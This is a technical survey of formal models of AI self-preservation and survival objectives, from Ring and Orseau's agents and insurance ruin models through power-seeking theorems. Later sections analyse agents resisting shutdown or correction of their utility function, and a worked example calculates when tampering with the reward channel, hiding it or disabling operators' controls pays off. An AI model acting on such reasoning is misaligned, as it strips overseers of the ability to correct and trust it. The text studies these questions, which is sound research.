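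The knowledge-seeking agent needs its program, because a simpleton would not choose informative actions, but Ring and Orseau argue that the agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent (Statement 7). In its place they consider a simpler agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever its percept differs from its prediction. If a replaced agent receives only predictable percepts, a surprise shows that the original program is running. But the original program can run without any surprise, so an intact program does not guarantee utility. The paper prints the two implication arrows the wrong way round, though its reasons are clear. The agent has to find something new, and may accept some danger to do so. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid.

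They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their arguments don't support so strong a conclusion. The companion paper shows that such an agent would turn itself into a simpleton to get new observations. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that an agent of this type explores its world optimally in the long run, for a class of horizon functions. But as Orseau acknowledges in the interview, the agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may treat noise as information and watch television static forever, which is arguably another form of self-delusion.

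*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, reproduces this failure in a simulated grid. A tile next to the agent's starting position emits random percepts. Two agents that seek improbable percepts stay and watch it. A third agent, which seeks changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in, explores the grid normally because the noise does not change those beliefs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* calls the first type entropy-seeking and the second information-seeking. Orseau developed the information-seeking version with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter for environments that involve chance.

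### When the environment computes the agent

In both 2011 papers, the device that runs the agent's program remains outside the world, has unlimited speed and cannot be damaged. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this device in two steps.

In the first step, space embedding, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can alter both, but a device outside the environment still runs the code. The environment can then treat agents according to their code. For any reward-maximising agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

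In the second step, space-time embedding, the environment also computes the agent. Let π_t be the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, and π_(1:t) its history up to then. The value of a history is

V(π_(1:t−1)) = Σ_(π_t) ρ(π_t | π_(1:t−1)) × [γ_t × u(π_(1:t)) + V(π_(1:t))]

Here ρ gives the probability of each next content, u is the utility, and γ_t is the discount weight. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, and no step at which the agent picks the best option. The only maximum is over the initial content π_1, which has a fixed length limit in bits. Only the programmers who write those bits make a genuine choice, and they are also part of the environment.

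Survival can still be the criterion for choosing the bits. Orseau and Ring describe a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules, like Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern that serves as its "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. With enough cells, the best square may have to learn about its surroundings and respond in sophisticated ways.

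Unlike the survival agent of 2011, whose program contains the utility function and calculates how to satisfy it, the best square need not represent the utility at all. It may protect its heart as a skull protects a brain, without any belief about death or preference against it. The rest of its original code may change completely, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it began.

Orseau and Ring admit that they know too little about ρ, the behaviour of the actual universe, to solve their equation. The equation avoids the puzzles of self-reference by computing the value of every initial program and picking the best, however that program deals with them. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines these puzzles directly, for agents that change their code only if they can find a suitable proof. A reasoning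 system that is too powerful becomes inconsistent, while one that is too weak blocks even obviously good changes.

Orseau and Ring also leave open which part of the computation is the agent, where its boundary lies, and what it means for the agent to live or die. In the cellular automaton, a designer settles these questions by naming a heart. They are harder to answer for a program that can copy itself and divide its work among many computers and robots. Orseau raises this case in his interview with Muehlhauser and asks how anyone could identify such an agent as a single thing.

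## Agents whose objective is to stay alive

After defining what counts as alive, a designer must also choose how to measure survival, because an agent needs a number to maximise. The number could be the chance of living forever, the expected length of life, or the logarithm of the chance of surviving the next few steps. Agents with some of these objectives take risks that agents with others refuse.

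### The chance of avoiding ruin for ever

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, rate an action by the probability that an agent that takes it will avoid ruin forever, which they call a liveness score. They do this to remove the planning horizon. An agent that adds up rewards needs a last cycle or discount weights, and Hutter, in his 2005 book, called the choice of AIXI's lifespan the model's "only significant arbitrariness". A liveness score needs no last cycle or discount weights. It is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of being alive after n steps, and this limit always exists because the probability never rises and cannot fall below zero.

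An agent whose objective is to stay alive has a state to avoid instead of a state to reach. Zimmermann and colleagues call the state to avoid a repellor. They illustrate the idea with a game that John Conway introduced in 1982. An angel jumps up to k squares at a time on an infinite grid, and after each jump a devil deletes one square. The angel wins if it can keep moving forever. The devil can always trap the angel when k = 1, but the angel has a winning strategy when k = 2, which took 25 years to prove. Some of the angel's moves are better than others even though it has no destination.

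Liveness is closely related to the two value functions for AIXI. If every percept carries a reward of 1, the iterative value equals the probability that the percepts never stop, and the recursive value equals S, the expected discounted time alive. Leike and Hutter object that an agent using the iterative function may have to settle infinitely many halting questions to compare two actions. This objection therefore seems to apply to liveness too.

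### An insurance company that may last for ever

The main example of Zimmermann and colleagues is an insurance company with capital u. It collects premiums at a constant rate c, and claims arrive at random, q per unit of time on average. Claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean z. The company is ruined when its capital falls below zero. If the premiums exceed the average cost of claims, the probability that this ever happens is

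ψ(u) = (q × z/c) × exp(−(1/z − q/c) × u)

With u = 1, c = 0.2, q = 0.5 and z = 0.2, the company takes in 0.2 per unit of time and pays out 0.1 on average. The first factor is 1/2 and the exponent is −(5 − 2.5) = −2.5, so the ruin probability is 1/2 × 0.082, or about 4%, and the company's liveness is about 96%. The company is never completely safe, but it can last for ever because its capital tends to grow, which reduces its risk.

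Zimmermann and colleagues also simulated a company that can invest. It starts with a capital of 1, receives premiums of 0.01 a month, and has a 10% chance each month of a claim averaging 0.2. They ran the same premiums and claims through 302 months from 1990 to 2015, once with all the capital in cash and once with all of it in the German share index, the DAX. The company holding cash did better at first but went bankrupt in month 273, while the company holding shares was still in business at the end.

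Expected claims were 0.02 a month, twice the premium, so a company that held only cash was certain to fail eventually, after about 120 months on average. Shares offered the only chance of lasting survival, but one run is not enough to estimate that chance.

Investing in shares does not always help a company survive. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) shows that a company that puts everything into a share with average return a and volatility σ is certain to be ruined, whatever its starting capital, if 2a/σ² is at most 1. For example, ruin is certain if the average return is 9% a year and the volatility is 45%.

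An agent that maximises its chance of survival may take the most risk when it is closest to ruin. *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments* (Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva, 2026) calculates the fixed share of risky assets that minimises an insurer's chance of ruin. In an example where premiums exceed expected claims by 10%, this share is 65% when the insurer has little capital and 24% when its capital equals 35 average claims. If the insurer can borrow without limit, the best strategy at low capital is "highly leveraged", according to *Optimal Constrained Investment in the Cramer-Lundberg model* (2011).

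### Living for ever or living for long

An agent rewarded with 1 for each step it is alive can make the opposite choice to one that maximises liveness, the probability of living for ever, even though the two objectives seem the same. Suppose policy A kills the agent at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise lets it live for ever, while policy B carries a 5% risk of death at every step. A has a liveness of 0.7 and B a liveness of 0, because an agent that faces a constant risk of death at every step will eventually die with probability 1.

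The discounted lifetime of A, as a share of the maximum, is 0.7 at any discount factor γ. An agent that follows B is alive in step k with probability 0.95^k, so its discounted lifetime is

S = (1 − γ) × (0.95 + 0.95² × γ + 0.95³ × γ² + …) = 0.95 × (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.95γ)

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted lifetime, γ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
| Discounted lifetime, γ = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | A |
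| Discounted lifetime, γ = 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.16 | A |
| Liveness | 0.70 | 0 | A |

The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.88. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which counts the next m cycles equally, would choose B for m up to 13 and A for any larger m.

Discounting has the same effect as a random deadline that falls in each further step with probability 1 − γ. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses this interpretation. The discounted lifetime is then the chance that the agent is still alive at the deadline, which comes after two steps on average for γ = 0.5 and ten for γ = 0.9. An agent that expects the deadline after two steps has little reason to accept an immediate 30% risk.

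As γ approaches 1, the discounted lifetime approaches the liveness. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, note that no discounted reward can express lasting safety exactly, but prove that a discounted reward can approximate it as closely as desired. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) instead uses the long-run average of a reward of 1 per safe step. If death is permanent, this average is 0.7 for A and 0 for B, the same as their liveness.

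### The logarithm of the survival probability

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the probability of surviving a fixed number of steps T. In each state s_t, the agent has some probability p(s_t) of surviving the step. The chance of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of these probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An ordinary reinforcement learner can maximise this sum if its reward is

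r_t = log p(s_t)

The reward is zero when the agent is perfectly safe and negative otherwise. An agent that plans with missing probability would seek death under strictly negative rewards, but Yoshida's agent cannot escape them by dying, because the sum always covers all T steps and includes the risks in later states even if the agent would have died before reaching them.

A two-step example shows that the agent's choice can depend on whether its rewards stop at death. Tomorrow the agent must face a danger that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, which gives a reward of −6.91. Today it can choose a survival probability of 99% or 10%, with rewards of −0.01 and −2.30. If both days' rewards count in full, the totals are −6.92 and −9.21, so the agent chooses the safer option. If the rewards stopped at death, tomorrow's penalty would count only if the agent survived today. The expected totals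 would then be −6.85 and −2.99, and the agent would choose the 10% option because it would probably die today and avoid the larger penalty.

Yoshida shows that when the states are uncertain, the expected sum is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the true survival probability. Suppose a path is equally likely to lead to a place where survival is certain or to one where the chance of survival is 1%. The true survival probability is 50.5%, but the average logarithm is −2.30, the same as for a known survival probability of 10%. The agent would therefore prefer a path with a known survival probability of 20%. This makes it too cautious about rare, very dangerous states. A state with no chance of survival would make the average minus infinity, and Yoshida assumes that no such state exists.

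In an experiment, a simulated agent lived on a three-by-three grid with food and poison and was not told which was which. Its battery lost 1% at each step, and it was most likely to survive when the battery was at 60%. An agent that acted at random rarely lasted more than 25 steps. The learning agent lived much longer, kept its battery near 60% and typically ate no poison. Training episodes ended at death, so the agent could in principle have escaped negative rewards by dying, but it probably had little reason to because it could keep its reward close to zero by eating.

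### Keeping a body in balance

Apart from the effect of poison, the reward in this experiment is −(E − 60)²/1000, where E is the battery level, so the agent loses reward as the level moves away from 60. Homeostatic agents generalise this idea by trying to keep internal variables such as energy or temperature near a set point.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed a theory of this kind for animals. They call the distance from the set point the drive, D, and define reward as the reduction in drive, D_t − D_(t+1). Adding up the discounted rewards from t = 0 gives

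Σ_t γ^t × (D_t − D_(t+1)) = D_0 − (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × D_(t+1)

Since D_0 is fixed, an agent that maximises reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last states count, so an animal that nearly starves on the way to a meal scores the same as one that eats at once. Discounting makes this agent avoid dangerous detours, although it also distorts the pursuit of lasting survival.

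This formula leaves out death. At the set point the drive D_0 is zero, so staying alive is worth zero at best, and less if any disturbance lies ahead. If death is added as an end to the interaction with a value of zero, a well-fed agent has a reason to die, while a starving agent with food in reach has a reason to live. The problem disappears if death leaves the drive permanently high, as a flat battery would.

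Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents whose objective is to stay alive could learn to meet several needs without a reward system outside their own bodies. These agents can also act before a need arises. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent learned to raise its temperature in response to a cue that came before a dose of alcohol, which would lower it. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose homeostasis as an open-ended objective for autonomous agents.

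As a stand-in for survival, though, a set point covers only dangers that affect the monitored variables. An agent that tracks its battery and temperature has no reason to avoid an anvil until it learns that an anvil can damage its battery.

### What the agent does once it is safe

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states, an agent has no chance of surviving for ever unless it reaches a situation from which some policy is certain to keep it safe. In their example, a robot on a grid sees only the colours of the cells, and each move has a 10% chance of failing. One policy has a 72.9% chance of taking the robot to a safe column, where it moves up and down between two cells for ever.

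Once a robot that maximises liveness can keep itself safe, every policy that does so gets the maximum score of 1. The objective therefore gives it no reason to explore, work or do anything else in particular. Ring and Orseau's survival agent stops exploring for a similar reason.

The insurance company is in the opposite position because its capital can grow without limit. Each additional unit of capital divides its ruin probability by about 12, but the probability never reaches zero. Zimmermann and colleagues write that accumulating reward matters only as long as it helps the agent to avoid the repellor. In their model it always helps, so a company that maximises liveness always has a reason to accumulate more capital.

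*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states, measured as entropy. Entropy is never negative, and an agent in a death-state has none, so these agents avoid death without any reward for survival. They also keep varying their behaviour when no danger is near.

### When every policy ends in death

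A physical machine probably faces some risk of death that it can never eliminate. If that risk does not shrink over time, every policy has a liveness of zero and the agent has no preference among them. It would be indifferent between a 5% risk per step, which gives an average of 19 completed steps, a 10% risk, which gives nine, and immediate death. An agent that maximises its discounted lifetime would choose the 5% risk.

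A designer could break the tie by comparing survival over long but finite periods. This does not always identify a best policy. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) gives an example in which no policy is "overtaking optimal", meaning at least as good as every rival over all sufficiently long periods.

The long-run average of Yoshida's reward does differ between the two risks, at about −0.05 per step for the 5% risk and −0.11 for the 10% risk. But a danger that occurs only once has no effect on an average over unlimited time. A policy that has a 99% chance of killing the agent immediately and is safe thereafter averages zero, the same as a policy with no risk.

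### Survival alongside other goals

Zimmermann and colleagues do not want survival to be an agent's only objective. They propose that negative goals complement positive ones, but do not specify how to combine them.

If survival had strict priority, the agent could rarely pursue its other goal. It could do so only when choosing between policies with exactly the same chance of survival, and for the insurance company any spending raises the risk of ruin.

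A threshold is more permissive. If the company must keep its liveness at 95% or more, it needs capital of 0.92 and can spend the other 0.08. But it cannot apply this rule again each day, because a company that always spent everything above 0.92 would never build up reserves, and a large claim or a run of smaller ones would eventually ruin it. The threshold has to apply to the whole policy, including all future spending. Chakraborty and colleagues search for policies that meet such a threshold, but when the agent cannot fully observe its state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists.

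An agent can also maximise its chance of reaching a target before it dies, which is the objective in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*. It would choose a one-step route with a 10% risk of death over a 20-step route with a 1% risk at each step, because the first reaches the target 90% of the time and the second 82%. Such an agent protects itself only as far as reaching the target requires, and has no reason to stay alive afterwards.

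The simplest way to combine survival with another objective is to add a constant to every reward, which rewards the agent for each unit of discounted time alive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a simulated body moved by muscles, with a reward of 1 minus a penalty for effort. The agent survived in 69.1% of trials. A second agent, trained only to survive, used more effort and survived no more often (68.3%), so the constant gave enough incentive to survive in this task.

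## What follows for self-preservation as a means to other goals

An agent may protect itself even if survival is not its objective. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can do more for the goal while it is running. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If the machine predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips, it has a reason to prevent that. By the same argument, it has a reason to keep its present goal and to acquire resources.

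Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things, such as survival, make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too.

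We can check this step directly for universal agents, because AIμ and AIXI take whichever action has the highest value, and that value already includes everything that matters to them. They protect themselves if doing so has a higher value than not doing so.

### When protection is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution lowers the probability that the agent's existence ends by δ and costs k in value. Let v_alive be the value of continuing and v_end the value the agent assigns to a future in which it has ended. The precaution is worth taking when

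δ × (v_alive − v_end) > k

Self-preservation therefore serves an agent's other goals only if continuing is worth more than ending. If death is modelled as missing probability, the value of ending, v_end, is zero, and the sign of the rewards can decide whether the agent prefers to continue, as in Theorems 7 and 8 of Martin and colleagues. The claim that self-preservation serves "almost any goal" is then limited to goals whose rewards the designer has set above zero.

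The agent must also have a model in which it can end. AIXI estimates δ, and its estimate falls as it survives. In the earlier example, an agent that has survived ten steps with a true risk of 10% puts its risk in the next step at 2.6%. It would therefore give up only about a quarter as much reward for a precaution as the true risk justifies. An agent that expects to keep receiving rewards after losing its hardware would give up nothing to prevent that loss.

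An agent has no reason to take precautions against a danger it cannot influence, however much it has to lose, because δ is then zero. AIXI may also wrongly believe that a precaution is useless and never test it.

Finally, survival is useful as a means only to the extent that the agent's end would prevent what it values. An agent that values only its own future rewards always meets this condition, because its rewards stop when its percepts stop. But an agent that values a result in the world may expect others to finish the work. Suppose an agent wants a disease cured and has a 90% chance of curing it if it keeps running. If nobody would replace it, lowering the risk of shutdown by ten percentage points raises the chance of a cure by nine points. If a successor would have an 85% chance, the same precaution raises it by only half a point, which even a small drawback can outweigh.

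A universal agent loses nothing if operators switch it off and later restart it in an equally good position, because no cycles pass while it is off. It has a reason to resist a temporary shutdown only if it expects to be worse off afterwards or doubts that the restart will happen.

These conditions don't include intelligence. A more capable agent may have more to gain by continuing and more ways to influence its fate, which would raise v_alive and δ. But it may also be better at making a successor, which raises v_end.

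### How many goals favour avoiding shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) approaches the thesis by counting goals. Its model is a Markov decision process, which is simpler than AIXI's model and has finitely many states with known probabilities of moving between them. A goal is a reward function that gives each state a number. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and it has a reward like any other state.

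What "most" goals favour is defined using orbits. An orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging one reward function's numbers among the states. One outcome tends to be better than another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the other.

Their main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so only where the agent ends up matters. If the agent can reach shutdown and at least one other state where it can remain, at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. If there are two or more other such states, then in at least one orbit strictly more reward functions favour ending up elsewhere.

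The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under a reward function, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and an alternative, A, gives a function under which A is best and the agent avoids shutdown. Repeating the exchange restores the original function, so different functions that favour shutdown become different functions that favour A. The functions that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber those that favour A. If there is another alternative, B, the functions that favour B add to those under which the agent avoids shutdown.

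Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's score.

They also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

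Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E averages over reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to a second one, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

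The action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others. It is safer to infer that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent that has been shut down can never reach any other state.

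### The same choice with death worth zero

In the model of Turner and colleagues, shutdown has its own reward, while death as missing probability always has a value of zero. Neither they nor Martin and colleagues compare the two cases, but the comparison is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can choose shutdown or any of three safe states where it can remain for ever.

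If the rewards of all four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best for 25% of reward functions, and the agent avoids it for the other 75%. If shutdown is instead treated as death, with a value fixed at zero, and only the other three rewards are drawn, the agent chooses death only when all three are negative. For rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of this is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5%.

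| Range of rewards | Share avoiding shutdown, all four rewards random | Share avoiding death, death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 75% | 100% |
| −1 to 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| −3 to 1 | 75% | 57.8% |
| −1 to 0 | 75% | 0% |

The shares in the middle column do not depend on the range, because shifting the range shifts the reward of shutdown along with the others. They do change with the number of alternatives, and with nine safe states instead of three, 90% of reward functions avoid shutdown. In the last column, increasing the number of safe states from three to nine raises the share from 87.5% to 99.8% for rewards between −1 and 1, but leaves it at 0% for rewards between −1 and 0.

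The two results therefore support the thesis for different reasons. Turner and colleagues rely on the agent having more options alive than shut down. Their proof needs a shutdown reward that can be swapped with another reward, and death modelled as missing probability has no such reward. A universal agent with positive rewards prefers to survive even if it has only one alternative to death, while one with negative rewards does not, however many alternatives it has.

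A designer can choose between the models by checking what value the agent's objective assigns to the time after shutdown. The universal model fits an agent whose rewards stop at shutdown, while the other fits an agent that has preferences about the state in which it is off, as an agent with a goal about the world would.

### What a count of goals can predict

Thorstad's main objection is that a count over rearranged rewards is "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. It acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of them would make it do something else.

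This is true of an agent whose goal we know. The count is useful only when we do not know the goal and have no reason to think one arrangement of the rewards more likely than another. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some arrangements may be more likely in practice, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

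Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states representing harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, the agent has three alternatives outside it, and rewards are drawn independently, the highest reward is in Dreamland 75% of the time, so most agents would choose to enter. If we reply that a sensible agent would value all nine states alike, Dreamland counts as one state again and the share falls to 25%, but we then concede that the number of states was never a reliable guide to what agents would choose.

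Treating death as missing probability avoids this problem. If we replace the single death-percept with a thousand different ones, AIμ still gives the whole collection a value of zero, as long as each brings a reward of zero. The drawback is that the universal model depends on the reward range.

Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it and warn that their theorems do not show what a real superintelligent system will do. Thorstad notes that "power" in their sense is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

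### Taking resources from places that do not matter to the agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares study resource accumulation directly. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At each time step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each of them. Actions can consume or produce resources, and some require certain resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the best available plan.

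They ask whether an agent leaves a region alone if the agent has no preferences about that region. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it uses some resources but never leaves the agent with fewer than it put in, as solar panels might once they have produced as much energy as went into them. If such a plan in region i produces resources that make a better result possible elsewhere than the agent could get without region i, then every optimal plan extracts resources from region i (Theorem 2).

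The proof starts with any plan that takes nothing from region i. A second plan replaces the actions there with the cheap lunch and uses the resources gained to get the better result elsewhere. This raises the total utility of the other regions without changing that of region i, which is the same in every state, so the original plan was not optimal.

Theorem 3 extends this to a region whose state has some effect on the agent's utility. If the agent can reach a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them, it extracts resources even if the region's state can change its utility by up to 3. If the state can change its utility by 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone.

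In an extreme example, each region of a toy universe contains a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one. As long as there are enough 0s to convert elsewhere, it burns all the bits in the exempt region, or all but one.

Self-preservation fits this model less well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death as a region entering a state after which the agent's actions have no effect, but they call such devices crude and somewhat ad hoc. Under this representation, the agent would protect the region if the improvement it could still make to the final state of the universe outweighed what it would give up to protect the region.

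In the model, the final state counts whether or not the agent is still there, unlike a reward that stops at death. Every plan ends with the agent halting in all regions. The agent uses its own operation as a resource and has no reason to continue once it can make no further improvement, whereas a reward maximiser with positive rewards always has another reward to collect.

### Body, program and goal

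An agent that acts to preserve "itself" may be protecting its hardware, its program, its goal or its source of reward, and protecting one does not always protect the others. AIXI has a reason to protect its hardware if it has learned that damage reduces its reward, but it has no separate reason to keep the program running on that hardware. In the Simpleton Gambit, a reward maximiser will give up its program for enough reward, although under the conditions in Statement 6 it guards its program as closely as a survival agent does.

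Everitt and colleagues examine goal preservation. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have in the next cycle. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates value. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win 5% if it no longer cared about winning. The figures below give the value it expects per game.

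| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves to follow from | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new goal | Either goal | 0.60 | 1.00 | Change |
| Ignorant | The present goal | The present goal | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Realistic | The present goal | The new goal | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove each of these results in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always optimal (Theorem 14). An ignorant agent is indifferent to switching, because it does not foresee that switching will change its later choices (Theorem 15). If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches (Theorem 16).

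The proof of Theorem 16 goes cycle by cycle. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy under which it would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one. The agent could keep the old policy, so an optimal agent would not make the change.

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation therefore holds for agents that foresee the effects of a change and judge those effects by their present goal, but not for all goal-directed systems. It also does not show that an agent will preserve its program as such. A realistic agent may rewrite itself completely, or hand over to a different machine, if the replacement serves the original goal equally well.

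Everitt and colleagues warn that once a hedonistic agent has replaced its original utility function, it may care only about staying alive to enjoy its maximum utility, or may not mind being shut down at all. They leave open which will happen, but in the simplest cases how death is treated determines the answer. If the agent gets utility 1 in each cycle until death and death is worth 0, its value equals S, its expected discounted time alive, and it becomes a survival agent. If the constant utility function also assigns 1 to every cycle after shutdown, the agent is indifferent to being shut down.

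Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist if its designers try to correct a mistaken utility function. Their theorem covers only changes that the agent makes itself, but the same calculation applies to changes made by its designers. A chess agent that expects a correction to lower its winning rate from 60% to 5% has a reason to prevent the correction. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning.

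Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal does not violate instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the necessary means to one's goals, because after the change the agent no longer has the goal it is failing to pursue. This is a fair objection to the claim that reason requires goal preservation, but it does not affect Theorem 16, in which the agent chooses before the change and its value function already evaluates the future by the agent's present goal. The dispute is about whether we should expect real agents to have such value functions.

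### Control of the reward channel

An agent can keep its goal unchanged and still fail to do what its designers intended. If the chess agent's utility is the last reward it received, Theorem 16 ensures that it keeps pursuing reward, but not that it keeps playing chess. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may alter the chessboard program to receive a high reward without winning. This is the same problem as the delusion box, and AIXI's dualism does not rule it out, because the class of environments AIXI considers includes some in which certain actions raise all later rewards.

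Control of the reward channel can also create a reason to resist shutdown where there was none. Suppose that honest play brings an average reward of 0.6 per cycle and carries no risk. Tampering brings a reward of 1 per cycle, but after each cycle there is a probability d that the operators notice and shut the agent down for good. With γ = 0.9 and death worth 0, the value of tampering is

v = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − d))

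The agent prefers to tamper if the risk d is below 7.4%. At a risk of 5%, tampering is worth 0.69. If the agent can reduce the risk to 1% by hiding what it has done or disabling the operators' controls, the value rises to 0.92. While it played honestly, the operators were no threat, so it had nothing to gain from such measures.

This argument holds only if the agent discovers that it can tamper, and it can't learn from honest play whether the reward comes from winning or from whatever the interface sends. It may never try if its prior gives little weight to tampering or a lot to severe punishment. The designers can also replace the reward signal with a utility function that depends on the agent's actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues say that this can prevent manipulation of the signal, though writing the function is difficult.

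The reward range matters here too. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the tampering agent receives 0 in every cycle, which equals the value of death, so it has no reason to defend its control of the channel. But honest play is now worth −0.4, so the agent would prefer being shut down to playing chess honestly.

### Whether universal agents seek empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents also seek power for its own sake. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the future that follows. Mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. An agent that can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes in a deterministic environment has three bits of empowerment, while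 an agent in a death-state has zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own later actions. They add a penalty for the difference between these predictions, ζ, and the optimal policy, π*. For the next k actions, they then write

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π*, ζ)

where D is the relative entropy between the two. As the agent learns to act optimally, D falls to zero and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that its tendency to seek power comes from curiosity as well as from the pursuit of reward.

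The conclusion does not follow from the equation. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, and learning closes the gap between the two without leading the agent to states where empowerment is higher. An agent in a death-state that predicts its own useless actions perfectly has also closed the gap, but both quantities are zero.

In a simple counterexample, one action leads to a trap that gives a reward of 1 per cycle forever, and every other course of action brings 0.5 per cycle. AIμ enters the trap and gives up all influence over its future. An optimal agent seeks control only where control leads to more reward, as in the ordinary instrumental argument. An agent with a separate bonus for empowerment would prefer the more controllable of two regions with equal rewards, as Hayashi and Takahashi say, but a designer would have to add that bonus.

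### Doubts about power-seeking by default

Even where control leads to more reward, it may be hard to predict which option an agent will take. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may have little predictive value because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. Death is easy to rank because it leaves the agent with a single future. It is much less clear whether an agent has more power if it keeps running without internet access or if it accepts a month's shutdown and then gets full access.

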